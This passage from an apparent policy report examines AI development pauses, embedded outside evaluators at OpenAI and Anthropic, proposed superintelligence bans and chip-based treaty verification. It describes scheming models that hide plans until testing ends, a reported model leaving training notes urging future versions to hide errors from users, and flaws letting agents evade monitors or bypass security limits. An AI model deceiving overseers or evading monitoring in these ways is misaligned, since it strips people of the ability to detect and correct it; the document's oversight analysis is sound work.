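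A threshold like this is a stronger rule than a waiting period if the test is good, because it lasts until the developer has met the condition instead of ending on a known date. Amodei includes a threshold in his fifth principle. A waiting period is easier to start with, because nobody has to agree first on how to measure capability or monitorability. Under either rule, someone has to check that the developer has complied. In October METR and Redwood Research disclosed flaws they had found in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

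## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic observes its 14-day wait, because they don't know when the company finished training a model or what its researchers then did with it. Someone therefore has to be able to verify a promise to slow down. Rivals need that verification as much as the public does, since OpenAI has less reason to hold back if it suspects that Anthropic is quietly using its newest model for research.

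Since July 2026, both companies have let in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees. These evaluators have found flaws that the companies missed, but the companies still decide whom to admit and what to show them.

### What a test of the finished model misses

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for hidden misbehaviour, argued in September 2026 that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

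The finished model may also be the hardest version to test. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) discusses scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. A scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at judging when to act on those goals and nobody can follow its reasoning. Earlier in training, it may still be clumsy or open about its plans.

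Suppose a half-trained model writes in its reasoning that it should behave well until the tests are over. Staff notice and train it on examples of better reasoning, and the sentence disappears. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the training removed the plan or just the habit of writing it down. In a similar real case, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave better, so a good test result is less reassuring.

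Apollo wants evaluators to test versions saved during training, inspect the training data, and read a record of what staff changed whenever something went wrong. In the example, the evaluator would learn from that record that staff had trained away a warning sign. Evaluators could do most of this work during training, so it need not delay a release. Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to see during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. It plans to do these assessments itself, so it has an interest in making them standard.

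### The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One from each | Six | Six from Apollo, plus staff of the other three |
| Duration | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | From 15 October 2026 | Agreements announced 16 November 2026; four months for Apollo |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Varies by task; Apollo and Transluce may speak only to staff OpenAI has approved |
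| Right to publish | A broad summary; only OpenAI got the full 61-page report | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without Anthropic's approval | Apollo will publish two reports, with limits on what it learns from staff |
| Redaction | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had | Narrow categories only; METR may dispute redactions publicly | OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

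METR has the most freedom at Anthropic, which encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But no other evaluator has this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, is in that tier, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

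At OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

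Apollo has unusual terms for publishing what OpenAI employees say. If an engineer mentions that her team skipped a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that information was missing but not what it was.

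### What the evaluators have found

Evaluators have been good at finding weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Besides the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions from monitors, the summer pilot at OpenAI found a way coding agents might have bypassed security restrictions and acted with their users' full permissions, CNA reports.

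These tests show that a company's own checks can miss serious problems, and that one or two skilled outsiders can find some of them in weeks. They don't show how many problems remain. The pilot assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and the company was expanding the system during the evaluation. The evaluators haven't verified OpenAI's repairs.

METR's November finding of faster progress at Anthropic is the most important result so far for controlling the pace of AI, although the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In an earlier METR exercise, participating companies had even more say over publication. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they shared their best internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

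Some doubts would remain even with better access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about how a model behaves outside the settings where researchers test it. Groups of agents make this harder because each agent can change what the others do.

### Are they like bank examiners?

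Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators keep resident examiners at the largest banks. Like AI companies, banks have secrets, and their mistakes hurt people who never dealt with them. But US law lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, while METR can see only what its agreement with Anthropic allows. California, which sued OpenAI in November over what it says were 80 incidents showing a loss of control, could ask a court to order the company to hand over documents. METR has no such power at either company.

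If bank examiners find a dangerous practice, their agency can order the bank to stop it. METR can't halt a training run or a release, but it can tell the public what it finds, whereas American bank examiners generally have to keep their reports confidential. Publicity may worry a company that depends on customers and investors, but it works slowly and the company can endure it. Under the law Amodei proposed in November, evaluators would work alongside regulators who could block a model.

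Banks pay for much of their own supervision, but examiners can stay fairly independent because the fees are compulsory and a bank can't stop paying when it dislikes a finding. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It has raised commitments of around $71 million, so it doesn't need fees from the companies, but it still depends on their continued cooperation because it can't assess an unreleased model without access to it.

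Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two already have a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should be independent, for example by not owning its shares or receiving funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Accenture's arrangement is hard to reconcile with those criteria.

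Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison with banks works against Anthropic because large banks get whole teams of examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. In 2012 the main regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, or about one for every 4,000 employees. Six people would match that ratio at a company with 24,000 employees, which is almost certainly more than Anthropic has. But AI agents do much of the work that METR needs to check, and about 30,000 of them were running at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, or 5,000 for each evaluator. Even with their legal powers, the 65 examiners did not prevent JPMorgan from losing about $6 billion on bad trades in 2012.

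### What six people can cover

Six evaluators working 40 hours a week have 240 hours in total. If they spend half of that designing tests, interviewing staff and writing reports, and reading one record of an agent's work takes 20 minutes, they can read 360 records a week. That is about seven times as many as reached a person under Anthropic's own system in August, but only about one in 280 of the roughly 100,000 records the system flagged each week.

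This is enough to find common problems. If 1 per cent of the flagged records showed an agent evading its controls, a random sample of 360 would miss all of them less than 3 per cent of the time. Rare problems are much harder to find. If only 10 of the 100,000 records showed such behaviour each week, the evaluators would still be slightly more likely than not to have seen none after four months. The system might also fail to flag the worst cases.

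Evaluators are more likely to find problems if they search for suspicious behaviour instead of sampling at random. They can also have AI do some of the reading, as the Hugging Face investigators did. One of those investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the AI's output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Six people who rely on such tools therefore have to spend some of their time checking the output.

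Outside evaluators can do much more if the question is narrow. At the pace of the March test at Anthropic, they could carry out six similar tests every three weeks if they did nothing else. Enforcing a waiting period is also fairly manageable. Evaluators could look up who had used the new model in its first 14 days, read a sample of the requests, and ask the engineers about the doubtful ones. They would need reliable records, but METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehaviour.

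Six outside evaluators can test particular claims a company makes about its model and report which ones they lacked the time or access to check. Whether the model is secretly misaligned is a much larger question, which they can't settle by reading.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

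The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing". The promise about auditors is also so vague that a company could plausibly claim to have fulfilled it by hiring a consultancy for a week, choosing the questions and keeping the report secret. Illinois, by contrast, has made audits a legal requirement.

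A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and breaking an advertised commitment may count as deception. It has opened an inquiry into AI companies. But it would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise this loosely worded, and Trump has signalled that he wants to leave the industry alone.

The Accord may matter most because companies can now cite it. OpenAI presented its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge, made on 12 September, to match Anthropic and give evaluators access like an employee's.

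### Has OpenAI narrowed its promise?

Many safety researchers think OpenAI has given its outside assessors too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR proposed in October.

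OpenAI replies that no standards exist for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo calls its own pilot an ambitious first step. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI voluntarily allowed valuable work and picked credible evaluators to do it, but that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. Judging by the published terms, he is right about both.

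AI companies have secrets worth protecting. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a few sentences, such as the details of an algorithm. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can copy. For short secrets, it has to rely on confidentiality agreements, because an evaluator can simply remember them. Evaluators can also have security failures. Attackers stole a METR access key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. METR (2026) considered both incidents near-misses and believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

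Some of what companies keep secret also matters for safety. A new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make the model harder to monitor. Even METR's agreement with Anthropic puts architecture off limits, so METR may have to infer such a change from how the model behaves. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) adds that evaluators have secrets of their own, since a developer that sees the test questions in advance can train its model to answer them.

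Trade secrets are a good reason to control laptops and copying, and perhaps to withhold access to Slack, where evaluators would see much that is unrelated to safety. They are a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which employees may speak to evaluators. An evaluator who has already seen source code and training data would learn little more of commercial value from an engineer who thinks her team skipped a test. Anthropic also has valuable secrets, and it encourages its staff to talk to METR. It wasn't always so open. Reuters reported earlier in October that both it and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

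OpenAI's staff may also be afraid to talk. In October the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak up. If he is right, approving more employees for interviews won't help much unless OpenAI also tells them clearly what they can say without losing their jobs.

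## Proposals for bans and international agreements

Waiting periods and embedded evaluators are both meant for companies that keep building more capable AI. Some people want governments to ban the most capable AI instead. A government that tries this has to define what companies may not build and deal with countries that allow it.

### From an open letter to a draft treaty

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and keep control, as well as strong public support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes this wording in a draft bill and attributes it to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders. Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon also signed, according to press reports listed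 in the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*. People with different politics could agree on the text partly because it is short. It does not specify who decides when scientists have reached a consensus or how to check whether a country complies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs. The coalition would also forbid research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations of the agreement harder to detect. People could keep using today's AI.

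In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing is a weaker demand than a ban.

US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Until when | Who decides | How they would check |
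|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Not specified | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and dangerous research | AI development no longer carries these risks | A coalition led by the US and China | Tracking chips and verifying their use |
| Sanders-Casar bill, ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Permanently | A new federal department | Monitoring frontier systems at every stage |
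| Sanders-Casar bill, pause | Developing advanced AI | The department has rules and a review process | The same department | Plans before development, approval before deployment |

The bill is stricter than the Statement in one respect. If scientists learned to control superintelligence, the Statement's condition could be met, but under the bill Congress would have to pass another law to lift the ban.

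### What the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their one-page summary from 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By 23 September, the definition required AI to exceed human abilities across most domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

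Suppose an AI system is better than people at 40 of 100 kinds of mental work, equally good at another 40, and worse at the remaining 20. The first version would ban it because it matches or exceeds people in 80 kinds, which is surely a broad range. The second would allow it because it exceeds people in fewer than half. If the comparison is with an ordinary person rather than the best one, even the second version bans much more than superintelligence in the usual sense.

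The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the AI's own functions. Casar adds the ability to develop new AI in place of humans. Read literally, this could cover models that companies already use. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol left notes during training about hiding errors from users, and Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, because the restrictions apply to dangerous capabilities and to advanced systems that meet certain technical requirements.

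People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, this would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who violate the law recklessly. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that an executive wanted to build superintelligence. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and the loss of their charters. They could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets.

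With penalties like these and such an uncertain boundary, cautious executives would avoid anything that might count as superintelligence. Supporters may welcome that, but it would also discourage some research the sponsors say they want to keep.

The new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Until the department was running and had written its rules, nobody could develop the most advanced AI. The sponsors give no end date for this pause. The EU took more than five years to go from its first proposal to having the power to fine model providers. An American department could be much faster, but the pause could plausibly last two years.

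### Why ban superintelligence, and why keep building?

The best argument for a ban is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, and people might not get a second attempt. Engineers usually make machines safe by studying failures, which they can't do if the first serious failure leaves the machine in charge. OpenAI's chief scientist has conceded that no company has solved alignment or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

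Some employees of AI companies support the bill for this reason. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of the present path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Their endorsements don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

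Supporters of a ban also doubt that regulators could judge each model individually. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, according to Common Dreams. They fear that under Amodei's proposal companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Whether this is true depends on the proposal's details, since a strict capability threshold could stop a developer altogether.

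Westover and Sheffield's argument is also a problem for the Sanders-Casar bill. If regulators can't tell how dangerous a model is, they can't easily tell whether it could overthrow a government either. MIRI's draft partly avoids this problem by limiting the computing power used in training, which officials can measure without understanding what the model can do.

Sanders and Casar also point out that AI companies have not kept their voluntary promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all once said they would stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to do so. This was already an exaggeration on 3 September, since OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, although it chose the length of that pause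 itself.

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice the benefits of more capable AI, which could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. ITIF published its statement on 3 September, when the definition still included AI that merely matched people, and its objection applies more strongly to that version. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Many of those could come from systems that are excellent at chemistry and ordinary at everything else. The temporary pause would still delay some breakthroughs. If a paused model would have helped researchers find a drug two years earlier, people who fall ill in those two years would go without it.

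A ban would also give great power to whoever enforced it. The head of the new department would sit in the president's cabinet, and the department could decide which companies may develop advanced AI and which of their systems to destroy. A president who disliked one AI company could use the department to help another. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, thinks the people who control AI are the danger. She may be too confident in telling followers on Bluesky that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming", but her worry about power applies to governments as well as companies. A treaty would extend the enforcers' reach to every large computer in the world.

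A department would be less dangerous if courts could limit it, it had to publish its reasons, and its leaders served fixed terms. A company that built superintelligence first would also hold extraordinary power, with fewer such limits. People who fear concentrated power therefore have to compare the two, and their conclusion probably depends on how likely they think superintelligence is.

### Restraint and racing between two countries

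The objection Casar hears most often, at least from the tech industry, is about rivals, and he says some people there oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Several company leaders have promised restraint on this condition. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that in February Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

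A table of invented scores shows why such offers are easier to make than to accept. The United States and China each choose restraint or racing, and each gets a score for how good the outcome is for it. The first number in each cell is the American score.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 60, 60 | 10, 80 |
| **US races** | 80, 10 | 30, 30 |

The United States and China both prefer mutual restraint (60 each) to a mutual race (30 each). But if China holds back, the United States gets 80 by racing and 60 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 30 by racing and 10 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and each gets 30.

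Verification can change this. Suppose the two countries agree to restrain themselves, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, early enough for the other country to start racing as well. Both then end up with 30. A country that cheats can expect

80 × (1 − p) + 30 × p = 80 − 50p

points, compared with 60 for keeping the agreement. Cheating stops paying once p is above 0.4. The inspectors don't have to be perfect, as long as they catch cheats fairly often and in time.

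Each country also worries that the other will cheat, but good verification reduces how much the two governments need to trust each other. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a country is better off keeping the agreement only if it thinks the other is at least 67 per cent likely to keep it. If they catch 80 per cent, that threshold falls to 17 per cent, because a betrayed country usually finds out before it has lost much.

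A large lead changes the choice differently. If the United States is so far ahead that it can slow down alone without being overtaken, holding back while China races gets it 45 instead of 10, because it gains time to make its systems safer. Racing while China holds back gets it only 55 instead of 80, because it was going to be first anyway. Restraint is then the better choice whatever China does. But China would presumably keep racing to catch up, so this holds only as long as the lead lasts, which Amodei estimates is a year at most.

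Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants American companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the government negotiates an agreement with China. Others want the agreement first. Stopping first would keep American companies from building more dangerous models during the talks, but if the talks fail, the American position will have weakened with each month of the pause.

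The scores also depend on a judgement about danger. If, as Trump says, "whoever wins superintelligence wins", the 80 for racing alone seems right or even too low. Most supporters of a ban think uncontrolled superintelligence would also be a disaster for the country that built it. If so, every outcome in which anyone races is worth perhaps 10 to both countries, and restraint is never the worse choice. A government that believed this could hold back without trusting its rival, though it would still want to persuade the rival to do the same.

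### Can inspectors count computing power?

Sanders compares an AI agreement to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Inspectors under that treaty could count missiles and watch the two sides destroy them. Unlike a missile, which has one purpose, the same chip can train a dangerous model, answer a pupil's questions or simulate the weather. Inspectors under an AI agreement would therefore need to know where the chips are and what they are used for.

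New chips are relatively easy to track because a small number of factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and check later that it was still where its owner said. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they can draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city, and need visible power lines and cooling equipment. Sanders also wants a moratorium on building new AI data centres, and violations would be among the easiest to see from a satellite. The moratorium would not stop existing data centres from running better algorithms.

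Chips that companies bought before any agreement are harder to find, and a small error in counting them could hide a large training run. If a country owned a million advanced chips and inspectors couldn't account for 2 per cent of them, 20,000 would be missing. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training may achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the missing chips could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about two weeks. They would need about 14 megawatts plus cooling, which an ordinary industrial site could supply.

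Inspectors who know where every chip is can use an electricity meter to tell whether the chips are busy, but not what they are working on. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. They could also ask the operator to keep records of the chips' work, then repeat a random sample of that work to see whether the results match. If 500 of 10,000 records were false, checking 100 at random would almost certainly uncover at least one false record.

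Honest companies may object, because inspectors would need the model's weights and data to repeat the work, and these are among their most valuable secrets. A company is unlikely to give them to inspectors from a rival country. The two governments could instead run the checks on a sealed computer that both had examined and that revealed only whether the records matched. They would still have to trust the computer, which is difficult when each has skilled hackers.

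Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to detect. The model produces huge numbers of answers, and the developer then rewards the good ones. While the model is producing answers, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers, so a data centre that claimed to run a chatbot could be training the next model for much of the day. Zuckerberg's proposal to put customers before research would be hard to check for the same reason.

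Developers could also get around an agreement by using small clusters and efficient algorithms. Suppose governments forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and register every group of more than 16 H100 chips. An unregistered group of 16 chips would need about five years for a run of that size, so few people would try. But the computing needed for a given level of ability has been halving about every nine months. At that rate, it would fall to a sixteenth after three years, and the same 16 chips could train an equally able model in less than four months while staying well below the limit on operations.

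The governments could lower the limit every nine months, but it would eventually cover computers that many people own. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research. With fewer researchers working on better algorithms and fewer chips for their experiments, efficiency would presumably improve more slowly. These restrictions are the hardest part to verify, since researchers can carry a good algorithm in their heads. Governments would have to rely on interviews, informers and surveillance, so the worry about the enforcers' power is most justified here.

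MIRI's approach seems workable against the largest developers, which need enormous numbers of new chips and could not easily hide them. It becomes less reliable over time, as smaller clusters become enough to train advanced AI. Such an agreement could give people years to work on control, but it could not safely rely on chip counts alone forever.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has rejected limits on AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He also ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its documents, because "artificial" made it sound fake. If that usage spreads, a law against superintelligence could become confusing to read.

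His administration prefers voluntary arrangements. In June he signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The White House Accord of September also depends on the companies' promises.

Even so, Trump discussed AI with Xi Jinping when the Chinese president visited Washington that month. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had gone further and asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

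An incident channel could be useful without any such agreement. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might mistake the breach for an attack by the US government. A quick call could prevent retaliation, but only after the company had noticed the breach and told Washington, which could take months, judging by the Medicare case. The channel doesn't change the scores in the table, because it doesn't let either country see whether the other is racing. Officials who have dealt with each other over incidents may find it easier to discuss inspections later, but there is probably no stronger claim to make for the channel at present.

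Leo McKee-Reid, who runs the AI safety start-up Neolithic, argues that China is also concerned about existential risk and that giving up on international policy now would be premature, Common Dreams reports. A shared danger gives the US and Chinese governments a motive to agree, but the United States and the Soviet Union also shared the danger of nuclear war, and they took decades to negotiate deep cuts in their arsenals.

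### The new Congress and the courts

The Sanders-Casar bill was still in committee in November and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though the sponsors can reintroduce it. Democrats won a majority in the November elections, and Sanders wants them to pass the ban, the pause and the moratorium on data centres. Casar said before the elections that the bill should be a top priority if his party won.

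Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so supporters would need many Republicans. Some Republicans share their worries, and ten House members from both parties urged their leaders in September to speed up pending bills on AI oversight. But those bills are much weaker than a ban. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised Sanders and Casar without endorsing their bill and called for "a more measured approach".

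If a ban has to wait for the next president, it is more than two years away. Hinton recently said Congress has "maybe a year" to act. His estimate may be wrong, but at the present pace of AI development, a law written for today's models would apply to very different ones by 2029.

A narrower law has a better chance of passing, and the companies will try to shape it. In October the industry drafted a bill that would override certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal institute LawAI, says this is the only federal bill that Anthropic has supported, and that it included none of the sensible measures in Amodei's November essay. As a test, he proposes that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports that bill.

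The new majority's committee chairs can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas (legally binding demands for testimony or documents) without Trump's signature. A committee could, for example, ask Anthropic for the analysis of bottlenecks that the company removed from METR's report. Hearings don't directly slow AI development, but they could give legislators much better information for when a president is willing to sign a bill.

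Courts can also act without waiting for Congress. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on a court's power to hold one company responsible for what its systems have already done. A judge who agreed with California could order OpenAI to change its practices, and other developers might change theirs to avoid similar lawsuits. Lawsuits work well for harm with an identifiable victim and a known date, such as a break-in, but they are a poor way to stop a system that nobody has built yet. An American judge also has no authority over a data centre in China.
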